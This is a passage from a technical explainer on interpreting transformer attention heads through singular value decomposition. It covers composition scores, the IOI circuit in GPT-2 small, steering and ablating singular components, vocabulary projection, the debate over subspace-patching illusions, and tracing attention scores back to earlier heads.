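and only the small matrix in the middle needs an SVD. If that SVD is $A\Sigma B^\top$, then $\Sigma$ holds the nonzero singular values of $W_{OV}$, the columns of $Q_O A$ are the write directions, and the columns of $Q_V B$ are the read directions. The result is exact because $Q_O$ and $Q_V$ preserve lengths and angles. The same steps work for $W_Q W_K^\top$.

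GPT-2's heads also add constant vectors, called biases, which these products leave out. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes them by appending a constant 1 to the stream vector and enlarging each matrix to match before decomposing it.

### Scoring a single component

To score component $k$ of an earlier head against a later head, put $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ in place of the writer's full matrix in the composition score. The strength $\sigma_k$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

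$$C_k = \frac{\|R\,u_k\|}{\|R\|_F}.$$

For Q-composition, $R\,u_k = W_K (W_Q^\top u_k)$, so computing $R\,u_k$ takes only two multiplications by thin matrices. Wang uses the thin factors in a similar way for whole heads, which reduces the computation needed to score each pair in GPT-2 small by a factor of 144.

The score of the whole head is an average of its components' scores,

$$C^2 = \sum_k q_k\, C_k^2,$$

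where $q_k$ is the component's share of the head's squared strength. A component with a high score but a small share can therefore vanish in the average.

In the eight-dimensional example, the whole writer had a squared score of 0.18, close to the chance level of 0.125. Its $e_1$ component scores 0 on its own, and its $e_2$ component scores 0.9, the share of the reader's squared strength that lies along $e_2$. Their weighted average is $\tfrac45\cdot 0 + \tfrac15\cdot 0.9 = 0.18$. For a single write direction, the standard deviation under chance is about 0.13, so the $e_2$ component is almost six standard deviations above chance, compared with half a standard deviation for the whole writer.

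Because $\sigma_k$ cancels, like the Projection Kernel, the component score identifies a shared direction but does not measure how much passes along it, so one has to look at the singular value too.

### Two channels in the IOI circuit

Merullo and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2 small, using one known connection of each type. The query connection runs from the S-inhibition heads to name mover head 9.9, the value connection from head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads, and the key connection from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

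The query connection is concentrated in very few components. Component 8.6.2 scores five standard deviations above the average component of head 8.6. The highest of 64 normally distributed scores would average only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest of 64 scores does not explain the result. The other S-inhibition heads also have one dominant component each, including 7.9.6 and 8.10.1. Each of these components is a one-dimensional channel, so the head essentially sends the name mover a single number.

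The value connection uses two dimensions. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 score far higher with the S-inhibition heads than any other component of head 3.0. When Merullo and colleagues inserted repeated tokens into long random sequences, the head's output along these two directions separated the repeated tokens from the rest quite well.

The key connection between heads 4.11 and 5.5 did not split this way, as no component stood out. Yet in Wang's scores for whole heads, every induction head has its strongest key connection with 4.11. Both results make sense if the connection is spread over many components, each scoring somewhat above chance. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that a head that checks whether two tokens are identical should use most or all of its singular vectors. An induction head does this check when it compares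 the current token with the token recorded in a key. One number can encode whether to avoid the first or the second name, but not the identity of one token among roughly 50,000.

### Removing one singular value

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these channels by removing single components and measuring how the name mover's attention changed. Their inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary", $-1$ if it all goes to "John", and about 0.7 on average in the unedited model.

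The edit removes one component by setting its singular value to zero. If $S'$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values after the edit, the new output and value matrices are $U\sqrt{S'}$ and $V\sqrt{S'}$. They have the same shape as the old ones, so the rest of the model can stay the same.

Removing the component with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, a sizeable effect for one of 64 components in one of several heads that do the same job. The exception was head 7.3, where removing the component had little effect on its own.

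Ahmad and colleagues choose components by their effect on behaviour rather than by a composition score. They give each component a mask value between 0 and 1 and train the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few components as possible. For OV and MLP matrices, a masked component still receives input, but from an altered version of the prompt, so activations in later layers stay roughly similar to normal ones. On the IOI task, only a small subset of the name movers' components mattered, and single heads seemed to carry out several functions along different directions. The method can be used without knowing which later head reads the signal, but it needs prompts, and the masks apply only to the task those prompts come from.

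### Steering along a singular vector

A rank-one component can only write along one line, so the effect of each point on the line is easy to test. Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with $\alpha u_k$ and varied $\alpha$ on 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

For component 8.10.1, moving $\alpha$ one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The component therefore signals which position to avoid rather than which name. Because the replacement vector came from the weights alone, no information from the sentence could reach 9.9 through the replaced head. Random heads and unrelated components did not have this effect.

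For the duplicate-token channel, they added vectors from the plane spanned by 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the first two names, just before the S-inhibition heads. This also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The experiment shows that later heads respond to these directions, but it does not reproduce the normal route, because head 3.0 writes its signal at the second "John" in the IOI circuit.

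The inhibition channel is also active outside IOI sentences. In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists, where they attend from the current position to items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues also found a version of the channel in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family. There, head 6.6 affects name mover 9.5 mostly through component 6.6.2, and induction head 4.11 connects strongly to this component through its values. Adding the component from the finished model to copies saved earlier in training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

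### A three-dimensional index for lists

If a channel can encode "first" or "second" as a single number, it might also pick items from a longer list. To test this, Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task. Each prompt lists some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. They generated 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last item whether or not it is correct.

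Scaling one component mostly moved the name mover's attention between the first and last objects and was not enough to reach every item. Merullo and colleagues then varied one component from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, in steps of 10 from $-100$ to 100, which gives 9,261 combinations. They left out head 7.3 because its effect was weak.

In the resulting three-dimensional space, one region makes head 9.9 attend to the first object, another makes it attend to the last, and the objects in between occupy wedges. The wedges get narrower with each additional object and begin to break up at around nine or ten objects, which may partly explain why the model struggles with longer lists.

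Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. The gains show that later heads can use this subspace as an index. But the edit requires knowing the correct object's position in advance, so it doesn't fix the model, which would have to work out the position itself. Larger models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse on longer lists, though more slowly, and it is unknown whether they use the same mechanism.

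### Finding circuits without running the model

Component scores can also help find unknown connections. Merullo and colleagues started from component 7.9.6 and scored it against all earlier and later heads. Many heads in the IOI circuit stood out, whereas scores for the whole of head 7.9 had been too noisy to show them. This step needed no prompts, but the starting component came from earlier work that used them. They also compared the scores by eye and did not count how many heads outside the circuit scored as high.

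A second search shows why such a count matters. Merullo and colleagues looked for components that connect to the queries of head 9.9 and found strong scores for 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0, none of which are in the known circuit. Component 8.3.0 had the highest score in the model, but removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so the strongest connection in the weights contributes almost nothing to the IOI task.

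Head 8.3 may have a different role. In 84 pairs of test sentences, it put about 35% of its attention on a noun that suited the verb, such as "book" before "reading", and about 5% on a noun that did not. Merullo and colleagues therefore suggest that it directs the name mover to relevant words. The connection found in the weights does not establish this purpose, and their causal test was inconclusive. Adding a large multiple of the 8.3.0 direction raised head 9.9's attention to the relevant token from 9% to 12% on average, but the results were inconsistent across examples.

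### Do the largest singular values matter most?

Strength alone is not enough to decide which of a head's components to keep. A strong component writes little when its input is small, and even a large output has no effect on a particular task if no relevant later component reads it.

In the IOI circuit, the components with the highest composition scores matter more than the strongest ones. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the strongest component of each S-inhibition head, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.04. When they instead kept only the component of each head with the highest composition score with the name mover, the inhibition score stayed at about 0.3, a little under half of its original value.

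On ordinary text, large singular values do matter most. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) divided the singular values of each weight matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest group always hurt predictions considerably. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values also hurt predictions, but the effect shrank with their size. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing groups in the middle.

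Fine-tuning made small singular values more important. In BERT, removing the smallest ones before fine-tuning on a question-answering task had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues decomposed individual weight matrices, each covering all of a layer's heads, so their results do not apply directly to the OV and QK components of one head. The results still show that discarding components because they are small can remove something the model needs.

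Choosing components by their connections avoids this problem, but it still assumes that the singular vectors are the right directions to examine. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proves that these vectors match the model's features under certain conditions.

### What changing a direction can prove

Many interpretability experiments patch a direction. They run the model on one input, but replace the activation along a chosen direction with its value on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output as expected even when the direction doesn't carry the relevant information.

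A patch can succeed only if the activation along the patched direction differs between the two inputs and the direction can affect the output. That direction can be the sum of two unrelated components, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the first component to change the second.

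Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. When $x = 1$, patching in the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from $x = 5$ changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1 = 5$. The patch appears to transfer the number perfectly, although the first hidden value never affects the output and the second is always zero without patching.

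Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in GPT-2 small that carries the order of the two names. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer. They ran one search in the hidden layer of MLP 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong name.

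| Patched activation | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8's hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, only the part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

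Removing the part that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it.

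In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the small network's third hidden value, which does carry the number. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output reduces the patch's effect to 20%, so the test would reject a correct explanation. But the effect is this small only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length. When it is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the patch gives the full answer of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because the network has only one output. This example therefore doesn't show whether the test works.

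Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing the answer, for instance by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so removing 46.7% of a preference is a lot for one component.

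Later work suggests that the problem can arise even without parts that are cut off from the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes directions that combine two unrelated things that the model does represent. Suppose one direction separates "man" from "woman" and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A direction halfway between them makes it look as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues used DAS to find such directions in trained language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

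The training objective can also inflate the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the table, patching the DAS direction in the residual stream has an effect 17 percentage points larger than patching the entire stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to objectives that reward ever larger effects, and they conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence.

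Merullo and colleagues were aware of the illusion and patched their inhibition components between pairs of IOI sentences. This removed 97.5% of the preference and changed 35% of answers. Their baseline of −8% comes from patching all of MLP 8, where one would expect little effect. A more useful comparison is patching the entire residual stream, which removed 123.6% of the preference and changed 54.8% of answers, though the patches act at different places. By that standard, a few directions account for much of the signal, and their effect does not exceed that of the full stream.

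The objection also applies less to their directions than to those found by DAS. Their directions come from the weights, so no training could combine two unrelated directions to produce the desired answer, and the heads do write along them. The removal experiment is the best evidence that the model uses them, because it only removes a signal that the head was sending. Steering is weaker evidence, since it can push a component far beyond its usual range. Wu and colleagues trained a direction within each head of layer 8 and found that patching it never produced the intended change of answer, while Merullo and colleagues could redirect the name mover's attention by scaling one component of head 8.10. Attention and final answers are different measures, but the contrast suggests some of the scaled signals were stronger than any the head sends on ordinary sentences.

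## Translating weight factors into words and features

Researchers identified the meaning of head 8.10's inhibition component through experiments on sentences. The SVD itself gives only 768 numbers for each direction. Interpreting a direction without running the model requires comparing it with directions whose meaning is known, and the obvious candidates are the tokens' embedding and unembedding vectors. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's embedding and unembedding.

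### Listing the tokens a direction promotes

Suppose a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$. Leaving aside the final normalization, component $k$ of its OV matrix directly adds

$$a_{ij}\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)\;W_U u_k$$

to the logits at position $i$. The text affects only the number in front. $W_U u_k$ is a fixed list of 50,257 scores, and sorting it gives the tokens that the component promotes most. Researchers call this vocabulary projection. The bottom of the list matters as much as the top, because a negative number in front reverses the order.

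In 2022, two researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Many of the token lists had a clear theme, and one head in layer 22 had a direction with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. The researchers also labelled 960 directions from the MLP input weights by hand. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions with several themes. When they used GPT-3 to label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, the interpretable share typically rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. However, GPT-3's labels tended to include themes that weren't there, and a second prompt meant to catch these errors only partly corrected them.

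Random matrices gave no themes, so the lists reflect something the model learned. They are still weak evidence about what a component does, because latent semantic analysis gets similar lists from the SVD of a table of word counts per document, without a language model. Ablation is more informative. On a prompt that called for "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered the probability of that word more than removing other directions did. However, removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

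Another check is whether the tokens a head writes suit the texts on which it is active. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) measured which heads of Llama 2-7B contributed most on code and on non-English text, then projected the write directions of some of these heads onto the vocabulary.

| Head | Contributes most on | Component | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.17 | Code | 4 | return, Returns, returning |
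| 17.25 | Code | 2 | iOS, Xcode, iPhone |
| 17.25 | Code | 6 | Android, apk |
| 23.6 | Non-English text | 2 | immagini, tout, pour |
| 13.17 | Non-English text | 3 | Queensland, Sydney, Austral |

The two kinds of evidence mostly agree, although the place names that head 13.17 writes suggest a topic more than a language. Ferrando and Voita found no heads for a single language and suspect that the training data contained too little text in each language. They show only a few components per head, so readers can't tell from these examples how many components are readable.

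A list of nearest tokens can also mislead when no token matches the direction. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, give the example of a direction for "a red apple", whose nearest token might be just "red" or "apple". They work with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space, and approximate each singular vector as a sum of a few concepts with positive coefficients. Their algorithm picks the concept closest to the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, favoring concepts related to those already chosen. One direction in the last layer came out as 0.31 "pink red" plus 0.16 "red telephone" and three smaller terms. Because the weighted concepts add up to an approximation of the vector, one can measure how much is missing.

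### Tables of token pairs

One can also express a whole head in tokens, without splitting it first:

$$T_{OV} = W_U W_{OV} W_E, \qquad T_{QK} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E.$$

An entry of $T_{OV}$ is the change in one token's logit when the head attends to another token. An entry of $T_{QK}$ measures how strongly a query from one token matches a key from another. In GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries but a rank of at most 64.

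In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) computed such tables for the heads of GPT-2 medium, chose a few heads by hand, and listed the 50 strongest pairs for each. Some heads paired the parts of words, and others paired words by gender, geography, spelling or topic.

After the first layer, the stream contains much more than token embeddings, so using $W_E$ needs a justification. Dar and colleagues start from a matrix $E'$ with $W_E E' = I$. If $\hat x = W_E^\top x$ holds the token scores of a stream vector $x$, then

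$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \hat x_i^\top \big(E' W_{QK} E'^\top\big)\,\hat x_j,$$

which is exact. But it is exact only if one keeps all 50,257 scores, and the top few tokens obtained through a true inverse represent a vector poorly. Dar and colleagues therefore use $W_E^\top$ in place of $E'$, which makes the table an approximation. They also leave out biases and normalization.

Their best evidence for token space comes from comparing two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The models have unrelated coordinates, and matching their layers by raw weights gave random results. After projection to the shared vocabulary, parameters from a given layer of one model mostly matched the same layer of the other.

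### Testing whether a head copies

A copying head raises the score of whatever token it attends to, so $T_{OV}$ should have large positive numbers on its diagonal. Elhage and colleagues summarize this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector $z$ of $T_{OV}$ is a weighted mixture of tokens for which

$$T_{OV}\,z = \lambda z.$$

Attending to the mixture changes the logits by $\lambda$ times the same mixture, so a positive $\lambda$ means copying and a negative $\lambda$ means suppression. You can't tell the two apart from singular values, which are never negative. For example, $I$ copies every token and $-I$ suppresses every token, but both matrices have the same singular values.

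The ratio $\sum\lambda_i / \sum|\lambda_i|$ summarizes the eigenvalues of $T_{OV} = (W_U W_O)(W_V^\top W_E)$ as a number between $-1$ and 1. Computing it doesn't require building this large table, because the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V^\top W_E W_U W_O$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

A ratio of 1 still does not guarantee that the head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$T_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -5 \\ 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

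The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the ratio is 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 2. The test describes mixtures of tokens, so a claim about a particular token requires checking the diagonal.

### The first layer, where the inputs are known

In the first layer, token tables need no assumption about what the stream contains. The input at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, divided by a number $\sigma_i$ that normalizes its size. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, insert this into the attention score of GPT-2 small and get six terms:

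$$\sqrt{64}\;\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ includes the fixed part of the normalization, and $b$ comes from the query bias. Terms that are the same for every $j$ cancel in the softmax. The first term is the token table, now with the correct scaling.

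Kamoda and colleagues used it to look for heads that join pieces of split words. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When "iens" is the current token, head 0.7 gives its highest score among all 50,257 tokens to "sap" and its second highest to "Al", which would make "Aliens". For "Jackson", the three highest-scoring tokens are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

To test this for the whole vocabulary, they checked whether each head gives high scores to the tokens that often come just before the current one in web text. On a scale where a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, head 0.7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the 12 heads. Head 0.1 got only 0.40. Its highest scores are for pairs of identical tokens, which fits its role as a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit. Head 0.5 had the lowest value, 0.29, and it has the highest duplicate-token score in Yamagiwa and colleagues'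 measurements.

So the weights of the first layer identify roles that other researchers found by running the model. But the table alone is not enough to predict attention on a given text. The current token is always identical to itself, and when Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on web text, head 0.1 attended mostly to its own position. The analysis also does not explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

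### Why early layers read poorly

Projecting what early layers write gives the least readable lists, even though the inputs to these layers are known. Researchers studying GPT-2 medium had the impression that most directions in roughly the first five layers were uninterpretable, but they did not test this quantitatively.

Vocabulary projection, $W_U u_k$, gives a component's direct effect on the output, but an early component acts mostly through later ones. Those later components can respond to any direction in the stream, whether or not it resembles a token. For example, the inhibition components in GPT-2 small signal the position of whichever of two names to avoid, and no token in the vocabulary represents that. The model may therefore rely heavily on an early direction even if its list of tokens is meaningless.

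The same problem affects QK matrices. Researchers had little success labelling them in GPT-2 medium, and suspected that much of attention depends on grammar and position rather than word meaning. For such directions, composition scores are more useful than a word list because they at least show which later heads can read the direction.

### One matrix, many factorizations

Everything so far assumes that the singular vectors are worth translating. But any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $A$ gives another way to write a head's OV matrix,

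$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top = (W_O A)(A^{-1} W_V^\top),$$

and each version splits it into 64 rank-one parts, one for each column of $W_O A$. The model's outputs are the same for all of them. Dar and colleagues sometimes use the columns as the model happens to store them, which they call subheads. The SVD is the version in which the read directions are perpendicular to each other and the write directions are too. This makes it unique, apart from signs and ties between singular values, but it is a mathematical convention, and nothing forces the model's own features to be perpendicular.

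A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head detects two features, along $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and writes the results along perpendicular directions $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$M = e_1 f_1^\top + e_2 f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The obvious description has two parts, one per feature, but the SVD gives the write directions $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, with strengths of about 1.26 and 0.63. Both directions mix the two features equally. If the head writes both features equally strongly, any overlap between $f_1$ and $f_2$, however small, has this effect. If it writes the first feature three times as strongly, the top write direction is only 12 degrees from $e_1$.

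In the equal case, vocabulary projection would give one list containing the words for both features and another with the two sets of words at opposite ends. Words such as "fire" and "ice" could end up at opposite ends this way even if the model doesn't treat them as opposites.

Yamagiwa and colleagues rank tokens without choosing a basis for the 64-dimensional subspace that a head writes to. They center each token's unembedding vector, scale it to length one, project it onto the whole subspace, and rank the tokens by the length of the projection. Every factorization gives the same ranking, but the method produces only one list per head and can't separate the head's themes.

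### When singular vectors match features

The singular vectors of trained matrices do relate to the data. Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of transformer weights with those of random matrices and found that some of the largest and some of the smallest differed. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations. Both sets of directions are perpendicular by construction, though, so the overlap doesn't show that either set consists of features. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) nevertheless proposes the singular components of MLP matrices as interpretable units that can be found without training.

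Franco and colleagues asked when singular vectors should match features, using a toy model in which every feature is known. Each token vector is a sum of features, and the basic version has 20 features in 10 dimensions. The model is trained jointly to identify the features in each token vector and to make a single attention head attend to a token when a chosen pair of features occurs, one in the query token and the other in the key token.

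Without the head, the features form ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. With the head and one chosen pair $(w_0, w_1)$, the QK matrix has a single large singular value, whose query direction matches $w_0$ and whose key direction matches $w_1$. This happens because $W_{QK}w_1$ must have a large dot product with $w_0$ and small ones with all other features, so it turns toward $w_0$. For the same reason, $W_{QK}^\top w_0$ turns toward $w_1$. Applying $W_{QK}$ and then $W_{QK}^\top$ to $w_1$ therefore returns a multiple of $w_1$, which makes $w_1$ a singular vector.

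The result held for more pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, each a little less strongly than the one before. All 40 features matched singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target response strengths.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers a single pair when the features are fixed. Let $x_i$ be the features that occur in query tokens and $y_i$ those in key tokens, and let $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top$. The best QK matrix for the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ is

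$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. It has rank one, and its singular vectors are the features after whitening, a correction for how the full set of features is spread out. They equal the features exactly if the set is isotropic, which means that it extends equally in all directions and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity.

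The correction makes the head a better detector. If the only query features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ points along $(0.8, -0.6)$. This direction is perpendicular to $x_2$, so $x_2$ can't activate the head, but its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. A singular vector therefore gives the direction the head uses to detect a feature, which can differ from the direction the model uses to represent it. Multiplying by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the feature, but in a real model that requires knowing all the other features.

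The theorem proves only that training on the attention weights recovers the whitened matrix and no other when the target attention comes from a head that already has that form. The whitened form is the least-squares solution for a detector that should respond to one feature only.

### Why the features become perpendicular, and when alignment fails

Several features can match singular vectors only if they are nearly perpendicular to each other, and training makes them so in the toy model. Overlapping features are harder to tell apart when the model reconstructs its input. The features that matter to the head therefore move away from the rest, which end up sharing the remaining dimensions. In a run with four pairs, the head's singular vectors first turned toward the most important pair, then the next feature shifted to become perpendicular to it, and the pattern repeated.

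Franco and colleagues prove a simple case with two pairs, the first already aligned. They add a penalty for overlap between the two key features. If perpendicular features can produce the target attention as well as any others, the penalty makes them the best solution. A language model has no such explicit penalty, and its features serve many heads at once. The heads of GPT-2 small have 18,432 query and key directions between them, which can't all be perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions.

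Real features are also far from isotropic. Franco and colleagues estimated how far by using the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. In GPT-2 small, the features' squared length along one direction is 11 to 56 times the average across directions. This is a deviation of 10 to 55 on the scale used in their Theorem 2, which bounds the misalignment. If query and key features deviate equally, the bound is informative only for deviations below about 0.11, so it gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

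They tested such deviations by stretching the toy model's features along one random direction and training only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. The chance baseline is also high, because even a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular axes.

Alignment also failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the chosen pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them. Many features of language are rarer than that, though language models also train on far more data.

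The SVD also can't separate features to which a head responds equally, because their singular values are tied. Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target, so their experiments avoid such ties. A head that checks whether two tokens are identical may need to respond about equally to many tokens, in which case its individual singular vectors may mean little.

The hardest case is a head that responds to more pairs of query and key features than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues tested heads with 5 dimensions and up to 10 pairs. The strongest pairs each kept their own singular direction, while the weakest all shared the last one. The heads could not distinguish these weak pairs and could even match the query feature of one with the key feature of another.

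Head 0.7 appears to be in this situation. It joins word pieces in far more than 64 combinations, but it has only 64 dimensions, so its singular vectors give at most 64 pairs of directions and many combinations must share them. Learned factorizations are one response to this limit, since they can have more parts than the matrix's rank. For heads that respond to only a few features at a time, the toy model predicts that a few singular components should account for most of the head's attention on a given prompt, which researchers can test in real models.

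## Tracing a particular prompt through singular directions

A head's weights determine its singular directions, and running the model once on a prompt gives the residual stream vector at every position. We can use both to calculate how much each direction contributed to the head's attention on that prompt and which earlier heads supplied the signal.

### Splitting one attention score

The SVD of the QK matrix splits a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ (also called the attention logit), before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, into a sum of 64 terms:

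$$t_k = \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

Once the stream vectors are known, each $t_k$ is a positive or negative number. Even a component with a small singular value can contribute a lot if both projections are large.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are the largest positive ones, and they add up to at least the full score. In GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Few terms also remained on 256 snippets of general text.

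The components each head used fit its role in the IOI circuit. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one, the S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six, and the name mover 9.9 used a larger set. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens. A different small set of components determined the attention score for token pairs that these heads did not attend to.

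### Finding the supplier

The stream vector $x_i$ is a sum of outputs, so its projection on a query direction is also a sum, with one part from each earlier head. If $S$ is the set of signal components, Franco and Crovella define the contribution of an earlier head $h$ through the query as

$$c_h = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top \Delta_h(i),$$

where $\Delta_h(i)$ is the head's output at position $i$. The square root splits each component's strength equally between the query and the key. They choose the sign of each $u_k$ so that $x_i$ has a positive projection on it. The contribution through the key uses $v_k$ and position $j$ instead.

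The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every head's output and attention weights.
2. Pick a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token.
3. Compute the 64 terms of that score and keep the signal terms.
4. Project the outputs of all earlier heads onto the kept query directions at position $i$, and onto the kept key directions at position $j$.
5. On each side, keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution.
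6. Return to step 3 with each of those heads that also puts more than half of its attention on one token.

The procedure skips attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to put most of their attention when they have no useful information to move.

As a small case, take a head with only four components:

| Component | Strength | Query projection | Key projection | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
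| 0 | 5 | 1 | −0.4 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The score is 12. Terms 0, 1 and 3 add up to zero, so they count as noise, and term 2 is the only signal. Suppose three earlier heads wrote everything in the stream at the query position. The next table gives the projection of each head's output onto the four query directions, and its contribution to term 2 and to the whole score.

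| Head | Dir. 0 | Dir. 1 | Dir. 2 | Dir. 3 | Added to term 2 | Added to whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| B | −3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |

Head A supplies 80% of the signal, so the trace keeps only A. Head B contributes the most to the whole score, at 12.6 points, but 9 of those points come through components 0 and 1, where A and C cancel them. The filter removes such contributions. This choice is open to dispute, because removing B and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the score from 12 to −0.6.

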